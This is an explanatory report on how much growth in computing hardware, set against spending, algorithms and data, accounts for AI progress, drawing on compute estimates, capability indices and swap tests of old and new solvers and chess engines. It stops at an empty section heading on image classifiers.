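# How far growth in computing hardware explains and predicts AI progress

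## From transistors to capability: the links and how each is measured

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, a very large calculation that runs on specialised chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He revised the pace in 1975, and Moore's law now says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chips have improved for decades, and AI developers have used them to build ever larger systems, which have become more capable. If denser transistors allow larger calculations, and larger calculations produce better AI, then a simple way to forecast AI progress is to extrapolate the growth in transistor density.

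How far that reasoning holds depends on how much capability comes from more hardware, as opposed to better methods, more data or more researchers. It also depends on whether hardware growth alone leads to AI systems that design their own successors.

A chart on which computing power and AI capability both rise doesn't establish that hardware growth explains AI progress or that it will predict future progress. Any two quantities that grow over the same years will correlate, and research staff, data collections and training methods all grew along with the chips. Causation can also run backwards, since systems that impress investors bring in money for more chips. The chart is also weak evidence about a period in which machines do the design work, because people did nearly all of that work for the systems it covers. Learning more requires measuring each link between transistors and capability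 separately.

### The links and their units

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Compute is the total calculation a task uses, counted in FLOP.

| Link | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors on a given area of chip | Transistors per mm² |
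| Chip speed | Operations that one chip can perform each second | FLOP/s |
| Price-performance | Calculation speed that one dollar of chips buys | FLOP/s per dollar |
| Compute budget | All the calculation that a developer's chips deliver over a period | FLOP |
| Training compute | Compute in the runs that produce a released model | FLOP |
| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency | FLOP, by the standard of a reference method |
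| Capability | What the finished model can do | Depends on the test |

Each row introduces a new factor. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,250 transistors on 12 mm², or 188 per mm². Nvidia's Hopper processor of 2022 has 80 billion on 814 mm², or about 98 million per mm². Part of the growth in transistor count therefore came from larger chips, so Moore's law, which describes the count, doesn't exactly describe density.

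A chip's speed depends on how designers use its transistors and on how precisely it stores each number. Nvidia's H100 AI chip peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. If a series of chip speeds switches number format partway through, it will show a jump that denser transistors didn't cause. Price-performance also depends on the chip's price, which changes with demand and the seller's profit margin as well as the manufacturing cost.

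These quantities vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Density rose about 520,000-fold, or 5.7 orders of magnitude, between the 4004 and Hopper. On a linear chart tall enough to include Hopper, every twentieth-century chip would lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same height, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, while one that quadruples every year grows about a million-fold and has a steeper line.

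Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. A compute budget is the product of several factors, so its growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of theirs. This lets us attribute one share of the growth to better chips and another to buying more of them.

### From chips and days to FLOP

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the calculation for hardware:

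compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × duration in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. It is usually between 20 and 60 percent during language model training, because data takes time to move through a chip's memory and some operations have to wait for the results of others.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s, which together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at peak. With illustrative round figures of 70 days (about 6 million seconds) and 40 percent utilisation, the run would total about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling the number of chips or days would double the total without any change in the transistors.

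A second estimate ignores the hardware and starts from the model, so understanding it requires some idea of how training works. A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The training program takes a passage, uses the formula to compute a probability for each possible next token, and compares the result with the actual next token. It then works backwards through the formula to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode a great deal about language and the things people write about. This stage is called pre-training. In post-training, developers continue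 to adjust the parameters on narrower material, such as good answers to users' requests or problems whose solutions a program can check.

The arithmetic of one step is simple enough to count. On the way forward each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The way back costs roughly twice as much, 4 FLOP. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is therefore

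C ≈ 6 × N × D

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which tell developers how to estimate training compute, give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the active ones. The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. They also report that the hardware and parameter methods typically agree, and differ by a factor of two at most even when some inputs have to be guessed. That uncertainty is small compared with the differences of several orders of magnitude between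 models, but large enough to make comparisons between similar models unreliable.

### Which compute counts

Laboratories use compute for experiments and inference as well as for training the models they release. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that don't produce a released model, such as small-scale comparisons of two training methods. Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it answers or acts. Inference needs only the forward calculation, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters, or about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for 405 billion parameters. One answer takes little compute compared with the training run, but developers can improve answers without more training compute by letting the model write out a long chain of intermediate steps first. A chart that plots capability against training compute doesn't show the reason for this improvement.

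What counts as training compute is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission excludes exploratory research that helps a model only through what people learn from it. It includes compute used to generate text with another AI system if the developer keeps that text private. Discarded text counts too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 is included. Erben and colleagues prefer a narrower rule that excludes this compute if the text could also be used for other models. The two rules could therefore give different FLOP figures for the same model.

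Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, causes a bigger distortion. The Commission's rules don't count the large model's training towards the small one, so a distilled model can have a low training-compute figure even though much of its ability comes from the large model's compute-intensive training. The split of compute between training stages has also changed. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

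Effective compute is an attempt to put hardware and method on one scale. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level and a new one needs 10²⁴, efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old one. This assumes that the new method has the same advantage in small and large runs. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because analysts infer algorithmic efficiency from performance, so a close fit between effective compute and performance is partly a product of the definition.

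### Four measures of capability

The measure closest to the training process is the training error, or loss. It is based on how much probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Zero would mean the model predicted every token correctly with certainty, and higher values mean worse predictions. Text is never fully predictable, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero. Loss changes smoothly enough for researchers to fit scaling laws, formulas that give a model's error as a function of its size, data or training compute. But users can't tell from a small fall in loss which jobs the model can now do.

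A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is the percentage that the model gets right. Because the score can't exceed 100 percent, it can't keep growing steadily. A score that starts at 20 percent and gains 20 points a year reaches 100 percent after four years and can't rise further. In practice, the curve looks like a flattened S: the score hardly moves while every question is too hard, climbs quickly once the questions are within reach, and levels off when only the hardest remain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adds that the ends of the S need not be at 0 and 100 percent, because guessing on questions with four options earns about 25 percent and errors in the benchmark can hold the best possible score below 100. A flat stretch at either end of the curve is therefore poor evidence that AI progress has slowed or has yet to begin.

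Ho and his co-authors at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind proposed a way round the ceiling, and Epoch AI now publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another for its slope, which expresses how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The three are linked by

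expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. A program searches for the numbers that best reproduce all known scores at once. The first version used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

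An example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* also illustrates the problem with ceilings. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the expected score is 25 percent for a model at 140 on the index, 48 percent at 145 and 72 percent at 150. Extending the formula gives about 88 percent at 155, 95 percent at 160 and 98 percent at 165. The same 5-point rise in capability adds 24 points to the score between 145 and 150 but only 3 between 160 and 165, because the score is nearing its maximum.

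The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The index is useful for studying hardware because it is fitted without release dates or training compute, so any relation found between the index and compute is not built in. Its weakness is that a single number cannot show how a model's abilities vary between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a specialised model can get a low index despite great skill in its own field, and that developers can inflate the result by tuning their models to popular benchmarks.

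The time horizon expresses capability in a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed people with the relevant expertise on tasks mostly in software and AI research, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fit a curve that gives the probability of success as a function of the time the task took a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours. Most employers would want far higher reliability than 50 percent. The same curve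 yields a horizon at 80 percent success, but METR (2026) warns against treating this as a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on tasks that the model rarely completes can lower its 80 percent horizon.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Steady growth in the index therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, so a claim that AI is "accelerating" is ambiguous unless the scale is stated.

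Neither measure translates directly into progress on designing new AI systems. To estimate from a time horizon how much AI speeds up research, METR would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and writing code by hand. That would require much more detailed records, such as screen recordings of researchers at work.

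## Hardware and spending series: how much compute growth comes from better chips

Under Moore's law, transistor counts grow 8-fold in six years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of 5 November 2026 that follows the top five models at each date, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. These gains are 0.9 and 4 orders of magnitude. On that scale, even if every doubling of the transistor count had doubled the compute a developer could afford, more than three quarters of the growth would have to come from other sources. That assumption is generous, because extra transistors stopped bringing automatic gains in speed about twenty years ago.

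### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

In 1975, Moore revised his forecast to say that transistor counts would double every year until about 1980 and every two years after that, which equals growth of 41 percent a year. Actual counts have matched this forecast fairly well, though chip designers report a slower pace since about 2010. The benefit of each doubling changed much more abruptly than the pace did.

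In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lowers the voltage in proportion. The area falls to 0.49, so twice as many transistors fit on the chip, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The power a switching transistor draws is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half its old value. Twice as many transistors at half the power give off the same total heat, so under Dennard scaling each generation of chips had double the transistors and a 40 percent faster clock without needing extra cooling.

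This ended around 2005. Very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage kept designers from lowering the voltage any further. At a constant voltage, shrinking the transistors and speeding up the clock by the same amounts as before roughly doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Intel cancelled two processors in 2004 because of this problem, and clock speeds have barely risen since. Computations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years for decades, but took about 2.6 years to double after 2000.

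Manufacturers responded with chips that do many calculations at once at a moderate clock speed. These chips suit AI because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split up and do in parallel. Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), parallel chips that Nvidia originally sold for video games.

### Splitting the growth into chips and money

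Four growth rates on the dashboard bear on the split.

| Series | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | No start year given |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys. Spending growth of 3.5× a year and price-performance growth of 1.49× a year multiply to about 5.2×, close to the observed 5×. Because the two rates multiply, their shares of the growth are proportional to their logarithms, which are 0.17 for price-performance and 0.54 for spending. Price-performance therefore supplies 24 percent of the growth and spending 76 percent.

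The close match is partly luck. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that training compute grows between 4× and 6× a year. The price-performance figure covers only chip sales from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, so it misses the first half of the period covered by the 5× figure. Longer series fit less well. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, and an older Epoch AI estimate has price-performance growing 1.35× a year. Multiplied together, these give 3.2× a year, while training compute grew about 4.2× a year from 2018. Better utilisation, a switch to faster number formats or errors in the estimates might explain the gap. Price-performance still accounts for about a quarter of the smaller total.

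Price-performance is also an imperfect measure of chip technology. Epoch AI computes it by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. This ratio was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to Hopper. Profit margins distort comparisons between suppliers. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times the performance per dollar and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times. But the Nvidia price includes Nvidia's margin, whereas the Google price is an estimate of what Google pays its manufacturing partners. If spending moved from Nvidia to Google, the average would rise even if the chips did not improve.

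Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits shows no gain. Training compute counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so the 1.49× figure understates the gain in FLOP per dollar for developers who move to shorter number formats.

Compute growth can be split into physical quantities without using prices. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.69× and the length of the run 1.53×. On a log scale, faster chips account for about 27 percent of the growth, more chips for 40 percent and longer runs for 33 percent. The three rates multiply to only 3.6× because some models lack data on some of the factors. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3× a year, close to the direct estimate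 of 4.2× for compute growth. The results depend moderately on which models are included. Starting in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year, and using only the five largest models raises the share from more chips to 48 percent.

Both methods attribute about a quarter of the growth to better chips, but they measure different things, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Chip speed rises partly because manufacturers sell larger and more expensive chips. In constant dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. Over the nine years between them, that is again growth of 49 percent a year.

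### Inside Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Chip speed has grown 1.41× a year, the same rate as Moore's law, but by Nvidia's account smaller transistors don't explain the whole gain. In 2018 Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said that its GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, while Moore's law predicted a tenfold gain. (Tenfold assumes a doubling every 18 months. A doubling every two years gives less than sixfold.) The claim that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law predicts became known as Huang's law.

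Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, later broke the gain down. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compared the peak inference speed of single Nvidia chips from the K20X of 2012 to the H100 and found a thousandfold increase in ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, a Blackwell chip. The table again gives logarithmic shares.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share of that gain | K20X to B200 |
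|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 13% | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× |
| Larger chip area | not listed | | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× |

**Number formats.** The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. A number a quarter as long takes a quarter of the memory and wiring, which alone would justify a factor of 4. The Next Platform, a trade publication, attributes 4× to precision and 100× to architecture. Dally's 16× makes sense for arithmetic circuits, because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its energy use grows roughly with the square of the length. On Dally's figures, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, a ratio of about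 18. But the H100 runs only twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, where the square rule would give four times. The split of the thousandfold gain between number formats and architecture is therefore debatable. Both accounts attribute only 2.5× to smaller transistors, and The Next Platform includes faster clocks in that figure.

**Complex instructions.** A chip spends energy on fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting the numbers it needs. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules, while multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes 1.5. If each multiplication and addition needs its own instruction, about 95 percent of the energy goes to overhead. Nvidia's matrix units, called tensor cores, carry out a whole block of multiplications on a single instruction. Each of these instructions spends 110 picojoules on arithmetic, with the same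 overhead. The energy needed for a given amount of arithmetic therefore falls about 16-fold, which is close enough to 12.5× to make that figure plausible.

**Sparsity.** Developers can set some of a model's parameters to zero with little loss of accuracy. Recent Nvidia chips can skip those multiplications, which doubles their peak speed, but only if two in every four parameters are zero. Training-compute estimates usually use the H100's speed without sparsity.

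**Smaller transistors.** Nvidia moved from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing over the decade. (These labels are names for generations and no longer match any real dimension.) According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's summary of the 2023 talk, this accounted for only 2.5× of the total gain. Better transistors also contributed little to the fivefold rise in peak speed from the H100 to the B200. By Dally's factors, 2× came from 4-bit numbers, 2× from joining two chips into one and 1.2× from better transistors. Since 2012, speed has risen 5,000-fold and energy efficiency 1,250-fold, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the 2012 chip.

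These are a manufacturer's figures for peak inference speed, and the number format changes between chips. Multiplying operations by bits, as Epoch AI does, and leaving out sparsity allows a like-for-like comparison. On that basis, the K20X performs 126 trillion bit-operations per second and the H100 about 16,000 trillion, which reduces the thousandfold gain to about 130-fold, or 1.6× a year.

Dally's factor also gives a rough lower bound on how much transistors contributed to training compute. A gain of 2.5× in ten years is 1.7× in six, which is 0.24 of the 4 orders of magnitude by which training compute grew, or 6 percent. Crediting transistors with the full 8-fold gain of Moore's law raises their share to 23 percent. The true share is probably between the two. Matrix units take up space, and designers had room for them only because each manufacturing generation fitted more transistors onto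 a chip. The journalist Joel Hruska made a similar point in 2020 when he called Huang's law an illusion that rests on Moore's law.

Several of the largest gains are available only once. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values, and it can be halved only twice more before one bit remains. With evenly spaced 4-bit values, rounding errors already reach 33 percent in the worst case, so Dally proposes spacing the values logarithmically to reduce that to 9 percent. There is also little left to gain from cutting instruction overhead. It uses 30 picojoules, compared with 110 to 160 for arithmetic, so removing all of it would save less than a quarter of the energy. Lithography machines can print only a limited area at a time, and each half of the B200 is already at that maximum. Adding more area therefore means joining more pieces, which raises manufacturing costs and produces more heat.

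Dally still expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. An experimental Nvidia chip has reached 96 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion for the H100, although it used 4-bit numbers and a very low voltage. Even if commercial chips match that, a tenfold gain would sustain Huang's law, at its past pace of roughly 2× a year, for little more than three years.

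### How long the growth can last

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute, so future growth depends mainly on whether developers can keep building larger clusters and running them for longer.

The length of training runs has the clearest ceiling. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change the chips or the method once the run has begun. Starting T years before the date gives T years of calculation, but with technology that is only e^(−gT) times as effective, where g is the rate at which technology improves. The product T × e^(−gT) is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that training methods improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is then 8.6 months, and a developer who starts earlier than that gets a worse model. Run length has grown about 1.4× a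 year since 2020 and should reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. They can also add chips during a run, which weakens the assumption that the hardware is fixed at the start.

More chips need more electricity. Fattorini and colleagues estimate that electricity makes up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, but getting enough of it to one place is difficult. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At these rates, about 70 percent of the growth in computing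 capacity at the largest sites comes from drawing more power and 30 percent from doing more computation per watt.

As of November 2026, the largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta plans to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028, which would mean the record doubles every 11 months. At the recent pace, the record would reach about 6 million by then. Plans can change, and a developer can split one training run across several sites. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any new site that breaks the record in January 2028 should already be under construction.

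Chip production is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, rather than transistor manufacturing.

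The leading laboratories' compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if they take a larger share of the chip supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4× a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the three laboratories together grew 4× a year and the world's total grew 2.5× to 3×, they would be using all of the world's compute within about three to five years. They would reach the limit sooner because other companies need chips too, and serving the laboratories' own customers uses compute that could otherwise go to training. After that, a laboratory's compute could grow no faster than the world's.

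Slow memory is one reason utilisation is low, and it may become a bigger obstacle. On Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules of energy, about 170 times as much as multiplying it. An H100 receives only 3.4 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so to reach its peak speed it must perform about 300 operations on 16-bit numbers for every byte. In the data from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, calculation speed doubled about every 2.3 years. Memory has improved more slowly, a problem engineers call the memory wall. If the gap widens, peak speeds will increasingly overstate useful speed. But useful capacity can also grow faster than raw compute. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year while raw compute grew 2.6×.

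Companies can still fund the growth in compute spending, but the present rate can't last many years. At 3.5× a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion today to $43 billion in three years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would depend on savings, loans or new investors. A separate analysis in August, based on Anthropic's expansion, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

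The physical limits of transistors are further off, and their timing is harder to predict. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, but at the recent rate of improvement chips would take several decades to reach it. Leakage and manufacturing cost matter much sooner. The machines that print the smallest features double in price about every four years, and the cost of a chip factory also rises with each generation. People in the industry disagree about how much improvement is left. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was alive.

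According to the dashboard, its main trends "appear set to continue through 2030". That is plausible for total spending and computing capacity, but less plausible for training compute, where growth of 5× a year would mean a further 600-fold increase in four years. Longer training runs will probably stop contributing to this growth before then, and the supply of chips is growing at half that rate.

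Outsiders may not notice promptly if training compute stops growing 5× a year, because developers have not disclosed the training compute of most frontier models of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grew 5× a year from then, the largest run would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Enough hardware exists for a run of that size. A site with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, running at 40 percent utilisation, would deliver nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. It is not publicly known whether any developer has used that much compute on a single model, so the 5× rate is better established for the years up to 2025 than for 2026.

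## Old programs on new machines: tests that separate hardware from software

Hardware and software have improved over the same decades, so a trend line can't separate their contributions. A swap test can, as long as old and new programs can attempt the same task. Running the old program on a new machine isolates the gain from hardware, and running the new program on an old machine isolates the gain from software.

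In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three SAT solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 PC and a 2019 server. A SAT solver looks for a way to set each statement in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 PC | 2019 server |
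|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, pooled | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, pooled | 124 | 198 |

The pooled rows count a problem if any of the three solvers finished it. New hardware alone adds 37 problems to this count, and so does new software alone, although software is ahead on the averages, 41 to 27. Changing both adds 111 problems, so a third of the total gain appears only when new solvers run on the new server. Hardware therefore gets credit for a third of the gain if the machine changes first, and for two thirds if the solver changes first.

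Fichte and colleagues conclude that software progress mattered at least as much as hardware progress. The table is better evidence for rough equality than for any exact ratio. A solver gets no credit for a problem that takes it slightly more than 15 minutes, so the number of problems solved doesn't rise steadily with speed. The researchers also left out solvers that use several processor cores, so the comparison omits one of the main ways hardware improved.

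A side experiment shows more clearly why the two factors don't simply add up. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written SAT solvers using several generations of methods, all in the same style and without hardware-specific tricks. His version of the method that dominated in the early 1990s solved 6 problems on the old PC and 4 on the new server, so twenty years of hardware progress didn't help it. With an extra program to simplify the problems first, it went from 4 to 45. His version of the method that took over in the late 1990s went from 31 to 98.

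### Chess

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76 percent. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion with a rating of about 2850, lost to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still reach Kasparov's level with modern software. (A hardware overhang is a situation in which there is enough compute for a task but nobody has written the program that could exploit it.)

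Hippke simulated old machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, could examine, and matching those limits to the speeds of old processors. Stockfish reached a rating of 2850 at roughly the speed of a desktop PC from 1994. A year later, Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) replaced general speed ratings with measurements of Stockfish on old processors, which moved the date to 1997. Programs running on the PCs of their own time didn't reach that rating until about 2006, so better software did as much as up to about ten years of hardware progress.

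*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) points out that testing only on old hardware understates software progress, because developers design programs for the machines of their own day. A full comparison also measures how much extra compute the old program needs to match the new one on new hardware.

Hippke tried this with Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. That result doesn't show how large the gap was, because a program that always loses could be slightly or far too weak. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares two versions closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one, so software contributed the equivalent of five doublings of compute. Good desktop processors became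 only 8 times faster in that time, which is three doublings.

Hippke credits compute with 30 to 50 percent of the rating gain, which looks too high. An eightfold speed-up raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, which is 50 or 30 percent of the 379- or 631-point gap between the versions, depending on who did the rating. But that gap compares the versions at equal speed, so it measures only the software gain. If the hardware gain is added to it, the total is 568 or 820 points, and hardware accounts for 33 or 23 percent. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and slower games could give a different split.

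### Planning problems

Companies use linear programming to find the quantities, such as the output of each factory, that minimize cost within a set of limits. Integer programming also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder to solve. Commercial solvers for both go back to the 1980s, so there are decades of old versions to test.

*Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) cites a test that ran twelve successive versions of the solver CPLEX on the same computers. Between 1991 and 2013, software alone made integer programming 580,000 times faster. The paper also reports a 320,000-fold hardware gain from 1993 to 2013, which would mean a doubling every 13 months. The hardware figure is a general estimate of progress in computers and was not measured by running a solver.

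To measure the effect of hardware on a solver's speed, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran a version of CPLEX from 2000 on a PC of that era and on a modern one. The modern PC ran it 21 times as fast on average. Under Moore's law, transistor counts grow about 1,000-fold in twenty years. Most of that growth did not speed up the old program because manufacturers used the extra transistors largely for more processor cores and new kinds of instruction, which a program can't use until programmers redesign or at least recompile it.

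The division between hardware and software gains depends partly on how they are counted. Koch and colleagues attribute a 9-fold gain in linear programming and a 50-fold gain in integer programming to better algorithms. But they let the new solvers use up to eight cores, so the software figures probably include some benefit from hardware that the old solvers could not use.

The averages also leave out the hardest cases. For 149 of the integer problems, no solver from around 2001 could finish within 24 hours, so there is no speed-up to average. Among nine examples that both old and new solvers could solve, the combined gain from new solver and new machine ranged from 33-fold to almost 44,000-fold. In the experience of Koch and colleagues, a problem nearly always goes from unsolvable to solvable because of a better algorithm. Hardware and software then both reduce the solving time until the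 problem is easy, after which most of the gains come from hardware.

The range is so wide that a carefully chosen example can support almost any claim. The solver company Gurobi (2017) presented a production-planning model that had become 43,500 times faster to solve. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from processor speed, which *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes as an example of a bold claim on the subject. The people who compile the benchmarks may also have an interest in the results. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that the head of Gurobi designed a well-known set of 1,892 integer problems on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years.

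*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers SAT solvers, board games, factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. For the tasks Grace examined, gains from software were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, which gives hardware between half and two thirds of the total. Instead of running a swap test, she often estimated hardware's contribution and attributed the rest to software, so any error in the first figure carries over to the second. She also warns that people tend to report on algorithms that improved quickly. In regular competitions SAT solvers got only 5 to 15 percent better per year, while surveys that picked their problems afterwards found much faster progress.

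### Image classifiers

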